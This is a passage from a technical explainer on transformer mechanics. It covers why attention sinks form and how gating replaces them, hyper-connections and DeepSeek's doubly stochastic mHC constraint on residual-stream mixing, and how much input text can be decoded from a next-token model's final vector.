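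Head width matters more. With the total width fixed, models with 512 heads of 8 dimensions had 11% sink heads, and models with 32 heads of 128 dimensions had 46%. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that a head needs enough dimensions to separate the sink's key from all the others. The models with wider heads also predicted better, with a perplexity of 10.1 against 10.7, but they differ in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to sinks.

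### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink to solve one simple task. Each sequence has a start marker, one trigger token and otherwise ordinary tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of all the tokens after the marker, including the trigger, when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else. The apostrophe head in Gemma does something similar, since it is active after an apostrophe and nearly inactive otherwise.

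The theorem covers a single layer of softmax attention. If the largest error on the task is small enough, then with high probability every position except the trigger puts almost all its attention on the marker. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some non-trigger position gives a substantial share of its attention to an ordinary token.
2. The output there has to be nearly zero, so the layer's value matrix must reduce that token's content to nearly zero. This has to hold for a sizeable set of possible tokens.
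3. Choose two tokens from this set that differ clearly in one part of their content, and place each one between the marker and the trigger.
4. The correct averages at the trigger are now clearly different. But the layer has erased both tokens, and the trigger's own value can't make up for the loss. The model must therefore get at least one of the averages wrong.

The marker escapes this argument because the model never has to report its content, so its value can safely be zero.

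Ran-Milo then replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one. This allows a simple exact solution in which the marker gets no attention. At the trigger, every token after the marker gets the same positive score, and dividing by the number of these tokens gives the average. At all other positions, every score is zero and so is the output. Small trained models also formed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU.

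In the terms used here, a sink is a required property of one-layer softmax attention on this task. For several layers, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. In one trained model with four layers and four heads per layer, a head in the last layer had no sink, although other heads did. The theorem also leaves out residual connections and feedforward layers, and it concerns worst-case error on an artificial task rather than average next-token loss. A language model never has to output exactly zero, so the proof doesn't carry over to language modelling as a whole.

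Súkeník and colleagues proved a more general connection between sinks and zero output. In principle, a head with a zero output doesn't need a sink, because the values of several tokens could cancel, or a token could attend to itself and have a value of zero. They rule out both possibilities if three conditions hold:

- The start marker contributes nothing when a head attends to it.
- In every sequence, the token vectors either are linearly independent or all point to the same side of some plane through the origin.
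- The head's outputs, over all the texts, span as many dimensions as its inputs, so it can't simply discard part of what it reads.

An optimal head that sometimes copies earlier tokens and sometimes outputs zero must then attend fully to the marker whenever it outputs zero. Conversely, a head that attends fully to a marker with zero value outputs zero. Measurements in pretrained models support the conditions on the vectors. Súkeník and colleagues also derive Ran-Milo's main theorem from a more general version of their own result, without Ran-Milo's strong assumption about which tokens can appear at the second and third positions.

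### Replacing the sink with a gate

If a sink is an off-switch, a model with a better switch should stop using it. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this at Alibaba by multiplying each head's output by a gate:

gated output = o × σ(xW).

Here x is the vector at the current position, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gate near zero shuts the head off, so its attention doesn't need to move. Qiu and colleagues ran most of their comparisons on 15-billion-parameter models trained on 400 billion tokens, with about 2.5 billion parameters active for any one token. Sun and colleagues later repeated the experiment in their own 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average attention to the first token in Qiu and colleagues' models and the share of sink heads in Sun and colleagues' models.

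| Gate | First-token attention (Qiu) | Perplexity (Qiu) | Sink heads (Sun) | Perplexity (Sun) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Varies with the input, separate for every entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 4.5% | 10.0 |
| Varies with the input, one per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 6.4% | 10.1 |
| Varies with the input, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 31.2% | 10.2 |
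| Fixed after training | 36.4% | 5.917 | 42.2% | 10.1 |

The best gate removed most of the attention to the first token and slightly improved prediction. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 52.9% to 55.3% on school mathematics problems. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, since one gate per head adds only 1.6 million and did better than adding 400 million elsewhere in the network. So a language model doesn't need sinks to perform well if it has another switch, such as a gate.

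Sinks may not have been doing much harm either. Qiu and colleagues tried a gate with a minimum of 0.5, which could never turn a head off. First-token attention stayed at 45.1%, but perplexity fell to 5.900, nearly half the full improvement. They attribute this gain to the gate's non-linearity, which lets a head compute more than a weighted average followed by a matrix multiplication.

Gating helped most clearly on long texts. At 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored almost the same on a retrieval benchmark, 79.8 and 79.5. When Qiu and colleagues extended the models' context to 128,000 tokens by changing the position signals, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated one 31.7. They suggest that ungated models depend on sinks to balance their attention, and that the sinks adapt badly to the new position signals.

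Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, measured how much the loss falls when attention heads have a proper off-switch. The off-switch is an imaginary token added to every softmax, with a value of zero and a learned score for each head. If nine real tokens each contribute 1 to the softmax total and the imaginary one contributes 81, the real tokens share only 10% of the attention. Compared with ordinary models trained on the same data, the loss was lower by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters, 0.0068 at 50 million and 0.0052 at 124 million. At 350 million it was lower by 0.0103, but the standard error was 0.0084, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

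These gains are small because the ordinary models could already learn to switch heads off by building sinks, and this learned switch seems to be nearly as good as a purpose-built one. The gains don't measure how much worse a model would do if it couldn't switch heads off at all.

Wang also distinguishes the switch from a second function, filtering out irrelevant parts of the value vectors. A gate that depends only on the token a head reads from can filter, but it can't turn the head off for one position and leave it on for another, so the sink remains. In the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, a gate on the values lowered perplexity to 5.820 but reduced first-token attention only to 29.7%.

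Some attention sinks spread information rather than act as off-switches. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink with similar attention patterns in image models. The first kind has value vectors less than a fifth of the usual size and works as an off-switch. The second has value vectors of normal size and adds the same information to many positions at once, which is the opposite of limiting communication. Gating removed sinks of the first kind but increased the second. Attention weights alone can't distinguish them, so counts of sinks in language models may include some that spread information.

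In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models with only about a million parameters. Gating did not have its published effect in these models, but changing the training objective while keeping the architecture fixed removed almost all of the sink. Results from models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but the second result is what we would expect if sinks form only when the task makes it useful for heads to be inactive.

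### Diagonal attention

A head can also avoid mixing by making every token attend only to itself. This is called diagonal attention because a token's weight on itself lies on the diagonal of the table of attention weights. In the example with tokens a and b, diagonal attention doubles both tokens in every layer, so the relative difference between them never shrinks. Avoiding over-mixing is therefore not enough reason on its own to prefer a sink to diagonal attention.

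Súkeník and colleagues found that heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal made up 6% of heads in GPT-2 medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama heads were still more than a tenth of that model's non-sink heads, which implies that over 94% of its heads counted as sinks at this threshold. Only 46% did at the stricter threshold of 0.8, so estimates of how common sinks are depend heavily on the definition.

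A sink leaves a token's vector in the residual stream almost unchanged, while diagonal attention transforms the token's own content and adds the result, much as a feedforward layer does. If that update is useful, diagonal attention can do some of the computation that feedforward layers would otherwise do, but if it isn't, only the sink, of the two patterns, avoids it.

Sinks may be more common than diagonal attention because they need smaller parameters. Súkeník and colleagues compare the sizes of the matrices that produce the attention scores for a text of N tokens, assuming that the token vectors are all at right angles and that the highest score must exceed every other by κ. The size is κ√N for the sink and κN for the diagonal, which for 1,024 tokens is 32κ and 1,024κ. The sink needs a smaller matrix because every token attends to the same token, whereas on the diagonal each token attends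 to a different one.

Parameter size matters because developers usually train with weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Súkeník and colleagues studied a task where some tokens copy their predecessor and others stay inactive. The overall size of the parameters in a trained sink solution was nearly flat beyond 100 tokens, while in a diagonal solution it grew almost in proportion to the length. So when both patterns would give the same predictions, the preference for sinks may come from the penalty rather than from the next-token loss. The penalty isn't the whole explanation, because when Sun and colleagues trained without weight decay, 34% of heads were still sinks, down from 46%.

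Súkeník and colleagues show that whether dense attention causes over-mixing in a complete transformer depends on the matrix that a head applies to the content it reads. For example, denser attention preserves differences between tokens better if this matrix subtracts half of whatever makes a token different from the average. Under diagonal attention, each token then loses half of its distinctive part. Under uniform attention over a long text, the distinctive parts of different tokens mostly cancel before the subtraction, so each token keeps nearly all of its own.

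In four trained models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, roughly half the heads met a condition under which denser attention always makes tokens more alike, and few met the opposite condition. Replacing Llama's learned attention with uniform averaging significantly increased the similarity between tokens. Sparse patterns such as sinks therefore limit mixing in these models. But the models learned their other weights alongside these patterns, and a model trained with uniform attention from the start might have learned weights that compensate for the extra mixing.

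### Slow mixing or an off-switch?

Both accounts describe the same mechanism. Softmax forces a head to put its weight somewhere, and if that weight goes to a token with a tiny value vector, the head adds almost nothing and so mixes almost nothing. Both also predict that sinks will disappear when the model gets a gate. However, removing the sink did not restore unrestricted mixing in the gated models of Qiu and colleagues. The average value of the best gate was only 0.116, so those models still suppressed most of what their heads produced.

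Other results do separate them, and they mostly favour the off-switch. Ran-Milo's single-layer models developed strong sinks, although a network with one layer can't over-mix through repeated layers. A network that needed only slower mixing could also do without a sink by permanently scaling down its heads' output matrices, which is equivalent to adding a fixed gate. Yet sinks persisted in ordinary models and in models with fixed gates. They disappeared when each head had its own gate that could open for some inputs and close for others. The sink evidently lets a head switch off depending on the text.

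The experiments on training length support the same conclusion, though less strongly. Early in a text, a head has few tokens to attend to, and often none may be relevant, so an off-switch should be especially useful there. That would explain why sinks nearly vanished when Sun and colleagues trained only on later positions, whereas the over-mixing account predicts the opposite.

Training therefore selected for the ability to switch heads off, and slower mixing was a side effect. Slower mixing is probably useful too, at least in deep models, because tokens become much more similar under uniform attention. No experiment has measured how much of the benefit of sinks comes from slower mixing. One way to test this would be to train some models with a switch that sets a head's output to zero, and others with a switch that makes each token attend only to itself. Both switches stop mixing, but only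 the first turns the head off. If the second removed sinks just as well at the same loss, preventing over-mixing would have to explain more of why sinks form than present evidence suggests.

The sink is a useful property by the earlier definition, since it serves a purpose in softmax transformers and a gate can replace it. It also shows that next-token training can limit mixing without any measure of mixing in the loss. The gradient only has to reflect that a head's output is making predictions worse.

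## Learned mixing between residual streams

Attention sinks limit over-mixing between tokens. Some newer language models also mix information within a single token position. They keep several residual streams at each position instead of one and learn a matrix that blends them. *Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design. DeepSeek found that learning the matrix lowered the next-token loss but also let signals grow too large, so it restricted which matrices the model could learn.

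### Four streams in place of one

*Hyper-Connections* criticises the ordinary residual stream for fixing in advance how strongly each sublayer (an attention operation or a feedforward network) connects to it. The alternative is to keep n parallel streams, usually four, which start as identical copies. If xⱼ is the vector in stream j, each sublayer works as follows:

1. It reads a weighted sum of the streams, Σⱼ rⱼxⱼ, and computes an output y from it.
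2. A mixing matrix H blends the old contents of the streams.
3. The sublayer adds y to each stream i with a separate weight wᵢ.

The new content of stream i is therefore

x′ᵢ = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼxⱼ + wᵢy.

Training determines the reading weights r, the writing weights w and the matrix H, all of which can vary from token to token. With a single stream and all three equal to 1, the update is the ordinary residual connection. Attention and feedforward layers still process one vector of the usual width, so the extra arithmetic is small.

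The design changes how strongly one sublayer's output appears in the input of another. In an ordinary transformer, that weight is 1 for every pair. With hyper-connections, the output of sublayer k enters the input of sublayer m with the weight

r⁽ᵐ⁾ · H⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ ⋯ H⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ w⁽ᵏ⁾.

Suppose there are two streams and no mixing, and an early sublayer writes only to stream 1. A later sublayer that reads only stream 1 gets the whole output, and one that reads only stream 2 gets none of it. Mixing the streams in between would change how much of the output each later sublayer gets.

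### How much the matrix contributes

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, December 2025), from DeepSeek, measured how much each part contributed. The baseline used fixed, equal weights for reading and writing and no mixing, which is equivalent to an ordinary transformer. Making the mixing matrix learnable lowered the loss by 0.022. Adding learned reading weights brought the total reduction to 0.025, and adding learned writing weights brought it to 0.027. By this count, the mixing matrix accounted for about four fifths of the reduction.

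However, the share of the gain credited to each part depends on the order in which the parts are added, because the first is credited with any improvement that another could also have made. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tried both orders in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, using models with 15 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active per token. The ordinary model had a loss of 1.678. Learned mixing with fixed reading and writing weights lowered the loss to 1.660, as did learned reading and writing weights without mixing. Using both lowered it to 1.657, so whichever is added first is credited with 0.018 of the total gain of 0.021.

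The effects of r, w and H overlap because all three appear in the formula for the weight between two sublayers. Learned mixing is useful but not required, because learned reading and writing weights can replace it.

### A signal amplified 3,000 times

The drawback appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, where the loss surged around step 12,000 and the size of the gradient became unstable. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the product of the mixing matrices across layers, which carries old content forwards and gradients backwards. They measured the product's gain by its largest row sum (for the forward signal) or column sum (for the gradient), using absolute values. A gain of 1 means no amplification, and they found peaks near 3,000. No single matrix has to be extreme to produce a gain of this size, because 60 sublayers that each amplify by 14% have a combined gain of about 2,600.

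A gradient step does nothing to prevent this, because the gradient contains no information about whether the step will leave the network fragile a thousand batches later.

For example, suppose a signal passes through 60 mixers with the same gain h and then through a weight w, and the correct output is 1. The loss is L = ½(h⁶⁰w − 1)². At h = 1 and w = 0.5, the loss is 30 times as steep in h as in w, because a change in h acts at every mixer. Gradient flow therefore corrects the output almost entirely by raising h to about 1.012. This doubles the combined gain h⁶⁰ and leaves w near 0.5.

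The loss is zero whenever h⁶⁰w = 1, so it doesn't distinguish between these solutions, but some are much more fragile than others. Near a solution, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, which here is (60/h)² + h¹²⁰. At h = 1 the limit is about 0.0006. At a combined gain (h⁶⁰) of 3,000 it is about 0.0000002, so with a step size that worked well earlier, the first small disturbance would grow rapidly.

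Real networks normalise the vectors that enter each sublayer, and common optimisers rescale gradients, so these numbers don't predict when a real model will fail. Amplification doesn't always make a model fail, either. The unconstrained 27-billion-parameter model still outscored the ordinary one on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. In Zhang and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter comparison, a model with unconstrained mixing had the lowest loss, so selecting designs by their loss at that size would have favoured unconstrained mixing despite its risk.

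### Matrices that can't amplify

Xie and colleagues solved the problem by allowing only doubly stochastic matrices, which have no negative entries and whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old ones, and mixing leaves the average over all streams unchanged. The product of such matrices is also doubly stochastic, so the combined gain stays at 1 at any depth. Xie and colleagues call this method manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC.

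The Sinkhorn-Knopp method turns the learned numbers into such a matrix. It exponentiates each entry to make it positive, then alternately rescales the columns and the rows to sum to one. If exponentiation gives the rows (4, 1) and (1, 1), one round produces (0.62, 0.38) and (0.29, 0.71). Further rounds converge to (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67).

mHC stops after 20 rounds and always finishes with the rows, so the columns can remain slightly off. Across the 27-billion-parameter model these errors accumulated to a maximum gain of about 1.6, compared with nearly 3,000 before. The loss surge disappeared and the final loss was 0.021 below the ordinary model's. The constrained model also beat the unconstrained one on seven of the eight benchmarks.

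A fixed number of rounds doesn't always keep the errors this small. Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, trained a 0.75-billion-parameter model with their own version of mHC and found column sums as high as 3.6 in the combined matrix. The constraint also doesn't remove every source of instability. When Zhang and colleagues trained 230-billion-parameter models at ten times the reference learning rate, the gradient norm spiked to about 1.9 million under mHC, but it stayed bounded in a model with four streams and no mixing.

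The constraint also removed most of the benefit of mixing. With fixed reading and writing weights, Zhang and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model with doubly stochastic mixing had a loss of 1.678, the same as the ordinary model. This is because the streams start out identical and receive identical outputs, and averaging identical vectors doesn't change them, so the four streams are equivalent to one. With learned reading and writing weights, the loss was 1.659 with doubly stochastic mixing and 1.660 without mixing. At 30 billion parameters, both of these versions had a loss of 1.561, and the ordinary model had 1.579.

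### How a safe matrix can still over-mix

A doubly stochastic matrix can't amplify a signal, but it can erase the differences between streams. Consider the matrix

H = (1 − ε)I + (ε/n)11ᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. Each stream keeps a share 1 − ε of its own content and takes the remaining ε from the average of all the streams. The content of a stream is that average plus whatever is specific to the stream. Mixing leaves the average alone and multiplies the specific part by 1 − ε.

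With four streams and ε = 0.05, the diagonal entries are 0.9625 and the others are 0.0125, so H looks almost like the identity. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, and after that many, 0.95⁸⁶, or 1.2%, of the stream-specific part remains. With ε = 0.005, 65% remains. A small difference in each matrix therefore determines whether late layers can still read what early layers wrote to a particular stream.

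Li, Sha and Yang (2026) generalise this example in *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*. They prove that a doubly stochastic matrix multiplies the stream differences by at most 1 − n·m, where m is its smallest entry. The matrix H above reaches this limit. They also prove that every doubly stochastic matrix shrinks at least one difference between streams, except for permutations, which only reorder the streams.

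DeepSeek's figures fit the theorem. Li and colleagues point out that in the 27-billion-parameter mHC model, the mixing matrices of single layers had many entries between 0.05 and 0.5. The products over 30 or more layers had only entries between about 0.17 and 0.35, close to the 0.25 that complete averaging would give. If the smallest entry in every layer is 0.02, 30 layers are enough to bring the product this close to complete averaging.

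The streams can remain different because each sublayer writes its new output to them with different weights, but older stream-specific content fades. Li and colleagues describe the extra streams as a memory of recent outputs. In the example, this memory lasts about 1/ε sublayers, which is 20 at ε = 0.05 and 200 at ε = 0.005. Anything older reaches the late layers only through the average, much as it would in an ordinary residual stream.

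### What training produced in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek later used mHC in V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers that it trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. In September 2026, Zhao, Li and colleagues measured V4-Flash's mixing matrices at all 86 sublayers in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* Most of the mixing takes place in the first 22 layers, where it is concentrated in a few places. From layer 23 onwards, most matrices are very close to the identity.

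Their measure is the average absolute difference between the entries of the matrix and those of the identity. It averages 0.046 in layers 0 to 21 and 0.009 in layers 22 to 42. For the matrix H above with four streams, the measure equals 0.375ε, so these values correspond to an ε of about 0.12 and 0.024. If the mixing were spread evenly over streams and sublayers, about 0.3% of the stream-specific content would survive the first half of the network, and about 36% would survive the second half. The real matrices exchange content mainly between particular pairs of streams, so some differences between streams may last much longer.

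Zhao and colleagues tested whether the matrices matter for prediction by replacing them in the trained model, without retraining it, and measuring perplexity on web text. The last column converts these perplexities to next-token loss.

| Replacement | Perplexity | Change | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | – | – |
| Identity in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | +1.9% | 0.019 |
| Identity in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | +41.4% | 0.347 |
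| Identity in all layers | 15.88 | +42.3% | 0.353 |
| Fixed average matrix in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | +0.2% | 0.002 |

The model clearly depends on its early mixing, but hardly at all on the matrices varying from token to token, since one fixed matrix per early sublayer works almost as well. Removing the late mixing left the average score on six benchmarks almost unchanged, at 84.3% compared with 84.2%. The 0.019 increase in loss is not negligible, however, because it is about as large as the entire gain from hyper-connections in the smaller models above.

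As with the removal of GPT-2's normalisation, these figures probably overstate the need for mixing, because the rest of V4-Flash had no chance to adapt. The 15- and 30-billion-parameter models that Zhang and colleagues trained without any mixing matched mHC almost exactly. Nobody has published the same comparison at the size of V4-Flash, but Tencent's preview of its Hy4 model uses four streams without mixing.

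Performance similarly depends more on some reading and writing weights than on others. A typical sublayer reads mainly from about two of the four streams and writes mainly to about two. Zhao and colleagues tested reading and writing separately, and in both cases keeping only the three largest weights for each token raised perplexity by less than 3%. Keeping only the two largest raised it by 12% to 14%, and for writing, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.8% to 58.2%.

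Most early sublayers read mainly from streams 0 and 1, while most later ones read mainly from streams 2 and 3. The streams' contents also remain distinct, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 between streams after the first layer, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction.

Smaller models organised their streams differently. Zhao and colleagues summarise an earlier study by Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov of hyper-connections in models with 120 and 360 million parameters. In those models, one stream came to handle most of the reading and writing and to hold most of the interpretable features, while the mixing stayed close to the identity. Making the streams start out less alike reduced this collapse onto one stream, so it isn't an inevitable result of lowering the loss. V4-Flash had no single dominant stream, but it differs from the small models in training data,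 constraint and size, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these was responsible.

A feedback loop could produce such concentration. The gradient that reaches a stream through a sublayer is proportional to the weight with which the sublayer reads that stream. A slightly favoured stream therefore gets a stronger training signal, which may make it more informative and cause it to be read more heavily. Zhao and colleagues suggest this mechanism but note that testing it would require records from during training. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) concludes from causal experiments that streams with very similar contents are not necessarily interchangeable, so similarity between streams is a poor guide to their function.

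### Little need for mixing, or a weak gradient?

The matrices in the late layers may be close to the identity because more mixing wouldn't lower the loss there, or because it would but the gradient is too weak to produce it. Zhao and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from the finished model, because both would produce the same matrices.

The gradient can become very weak. Take two streams that exchange a share q of their content, so that H has the rows (1 − q, q) and (q, 1 − q). Li and colleagues show that under gradient flow on the inputs to Sinkhorn-Knopp, q changes at a rate proportional to q²(1 − q)². If q starts small, it therefore changes very slowly, even when more mixing would lower the loss. If the constant of proportionality is 1, doubling q takes at least 5 units of time from q = 0.1 and at least 500 from q = 0.001. Positional bias in transformers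 without position embeddings grew slowly at first for a similar reason.

The choice of optimiser weakens this explanation, though. DeepSeek trained mHC with AdamW, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size and so largely compensates for small gradients. In a simulation by Li and colleagues, the related optimiser Adam took 1.4 to 3.3 units of time to move away from the identity, across a ten-thousandfold range of starting distances. The early layers of V4-Flash also suggest that the gradient can move the matrices away from the identity. If DeepSeek started all the matrices near the identity, training moved the early ones much further than the late ones under the same constraint.

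The starting point still has a strong influence. *cmHC* (2026) examines mHC-lite, a variant that builds H as a weighted average of the 24 possible permutations of four streams. It normally starts with over 99% of the weight on the identity, and the matrices stay close to it. When the researchers favoured a different permutation at the start, the average matrix stayed close to that one for all 10,000 training steps. The loss therefore doesn't specifically favour the identity. This makes sense because reordering the streams changes only their labels, as long as the reading and writing weights change to match. But the experiment doesn't show whether blending the streams would have helped, since the matrices would stay near their starting point if the gradient were weak or if blending were unnecessary.

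### More mixing, or mixing without forgetting

Forcing the streams to mix tests whether training had missed an improvement. *cmHC* replaces each matrix with a blend of itself and complete averaging, which sets a minimum amount of mixing, ε, that training can't remove. The table shows results for a small model with 48 sublayers and about 360 million parameters. Each figure is a validation loss averaged over three runs on one of two collections of web text.

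| Streams and mixing | OpenWebText | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 3.244 | 3.227 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 3.191 | 3.182 |
| Four streams, mHC | 3.192 | 3.184 |
| ε of at least 0.04 in the first 2 sublayers | 3.190 | 3.182 |
| ε of at least 0.04 in all sublayers | 3.203 | 3.192 |
| ε of at least 0.4 in all sublayers | 3.217 | 3.205 |

Forced mixing throughout the network clearly made prediction worse, as expected from the over-mixing argument. Even at ε = 0.04, at most 14% of a stream-specific signal can remain after all 48 sublayers. Forcing mixing only in the first two sublayers gave slightly better results than mHC, but the difference from four streams without mixing was smaller than the variation between runs. So in this model, training without forced mixing had missed very little that would improve prediction.

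The published advantage in larger models is also either small or measured early in training. At 6 billion parameters, the training loss was 0.002 lower than with mHC after 71,500 steps. At 300 billion, it was 0.016 lower, but this was measured after only 2,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues instead loosened the constraint. They argue that doubly stochastic matrices stay near the identity because moving away from it destroys differences that the model needs. Their alternative still requires rows and columns to sum to one and forbids amplification, but it allows negative entries, so the matrix can blend streams without losing anything. With three streams, for example, the rows of H could be (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Each new stream combines all three old ones, but the matrix only rotates the differences between them and leaves their overall size unchanged.

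The new matrices also started at the identity, but training moved them away from it. The four streams can differ from one another in three independent directions. In the 0.75-billion-parameter model, the matrices preserved two of these almost completely and weakened the third, at one point to 77% of its size per sublayer. The cosine similarity between streams fell to nearly zero in the early and middle layers, but stayed above 0.4 under the doubly stochastic constraint. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 46.1% with mHC to 47.1%, and in two larger models from 49.4% to 50.2% and from 49.5% to 50.7%. The method also did better than four streams without mixing in all three models.

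This is the best evidence that next-token training can find a use for mixing when mixing doesn't force the model to forget. The benchmark gains are modest, however, and models of this size scored close to guessing on some of the tests. The new method also changes how the learned numbers determine the matrix, which might make it easier to train. In *go-mHC*, Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026) found that such a change can matter even when the constraint stays the same. Their way of constructing doubly stochastic matrices learned artificial mixing tasks up to ten times faster than earlier ones, and they suspect this is partly because it avoids the flat regions of the exponential function.

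## How much of the input a next-token model retains

Too much mixing, between tokens or between streams, can make a model lose details of its input. A trained model can retain information in three senses. Information is *present* in an internal state if different inputs lead to different states, *extractable* if a practical decoder can recover it, and *used* if it affects the model's predictions. Input recoverability, the share of the original text that a decoder can reconstruct from a state, measures extractable information. Unlike graph fidelity, it depends on the decoder as well as the model.

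A model can answer wrongly and still retain the right answer. Suppose it chooses between A and B, always gives A a score of 5, and gives B a score of 4 when B is right and 1 when it isn't. The model answers A every time, but B's score always shows which answer is right. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a similar example. Something similar happens in real models. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier found the right answer in the final layer in 73.9% of the cases the model got wrong.

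A model can also retain extractable information without using it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a classifier could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although a classifier could read little from them.

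### Decoding a text from one vector

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, measured how much text a decoder can extract from a single vector:

1. Train a model on some task, then freeze its parameters.
2. Give it a text and keep only the last layer's vector at the last token.
3. Train a decoder, usually of the same size and design as the model, to reproduce the whole text from that vector.
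4. On new texts, count how many tokens the decoder gets right in the right position.

Badger mainly compared next-token models with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their own input. He tested transformers with vectors of 512 numbers and *masked mixers* with vectors of 1,024. A masked mixer replaces attention with learned weights that don't depend on the text. The table shows the share of tokens recovered from 512-token passages of educational web text.

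| Frozen model | Masked mixer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.67% | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 5.48% | 5.01% |
| Next-token prediction, then document retrieval | 5.45% | 5.29% |
| Autoencoder with a new decoder | 76.96% | 33.5% |
| Autoencoder with its original decoder | 91.84% | 43.3% |

Next-token training added less than one percentage point to the untrained result. The two untrained networks have identical scores, which suggests that their decoders mostly guessed the most common token. Vector size doesn't explain the low scores, since autoencoders with vectors of the same size did far better, recovering 99.6% (mixer) and 95.4% (transformer) on 256-token passages with their original decoders.

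The last two rows show that the new decoders missed some of what was there. This shortfall may be larger for next-token models, because nothing in their training made the last vector easy to decode. Badger also limited the search for a decoder to about 24 hours of computation on one H100, a powerful AI chip. So 5% is a lower limit on what the vector contains.

Counting correct tokens also misses partial information. Next-token training lowered the transformer decoder's loss from 6.64 to 6.21 per token. Over 512 tokens, that is about 320 bits, which could convey a lot about a text's subject but very little of its wording. The mixer's gain was about 90 bits.

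Larger models did little better on long texts. Badger decoded vectors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained with over 1,000 times as much computation as the small transformers. The decoder recovered 34.8% of a 16-token text (about 6 tokens), 11.2% of a 64-token text (about 7 tokens) and 5.3% of a 512-token text.

*Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) recovered more from a single vector by using a pretrained language model as the decoder and choosing the best layer of the model under study. On 16-token Wikipedia passages, it recovered roughly half the words, by a measure that ignores word order. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score fell from about 0.60 at 8 tokens to 0.36 at 64. The decoder recovered the subject much better than the wording. In one case, it turned a list of 18 films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into a list of 14 for the 80th. Performance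 collapsed when the researchers paired vectors with unrelated texts, so the decoder was using information from the vectors and not just inventing plausible text.

### Two pasts with the same future

Badger attributes the low recovery to the objective. Next-token prediction is non-invertible because many different texts have the same next token, so the token doesn't identify the text.

Suppose a story begins with either "Ann tossed a coin" or "Bob tossed a coin", with equal probability, and the name makes no difference to anything that follows. Every continuation then has the same probability after either opening, so a next-token model that reaches the same state for both can still predict the rest of the story as well as possible. An autoencoder that merges the two openings can't reliably reconstruct the name. Its decoder can do no better than give each name a probability of 0.5, which adds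 ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss on each text.

So the next-token loss gives no reason to keep the two openings apart, but it may give no reason to merge them either. Let h be the final vector, U the matrix that turns it into token scores, q the model's probabilities and p the true ones. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is Uᵀ(q − p). If a direction n has no effect on the scores, so that Un = 0, the slope of the loss along n is

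nᵀUᵀ(q − p) = (Un)ᵀ(q − p) = 0.

The two states can differ along n by any amount without changing the loss. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also identifies movement in directions that don't affect the output. Most language models have many more tokens in their vocabulary than numbers in h, so there may be no direction in which the final vector can change without changing the predictions. In that case, identical predictions require identical final vectors, and the loss favours merging the two openings at the final layer. Earlier layers are much less constrained to merge them.

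In real text, the name often does matter later. If Ann returns three sentences on, retaining her name lowers the loss there. But a transformer can use attention to fetch the name from where it first appeared, so the vector after "coin" doesn't have to contain it. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that this ability removes the pressure to compress the past into one state. Badger's 5% therefore describes one vector, and the model also keeps vectors for every earlier token.

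Teoh and colleagues also tested a case where different pasts have the same future, using simulated taxi routes through Manhattan. Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination should get the same continuation. A transformer trained only on next-token prediction gave identical continuations for 65% of such pairs, although its top prediction was always a legal turn. Adding a second objective, predicting the model's next internal state from the current one and the next token, raised that share to 71%. It also cut the effective number of dimensions in the states from 160 to 53, which suggests that next-token training alone had kept many distinctions that didn't matter for the rest of the route.

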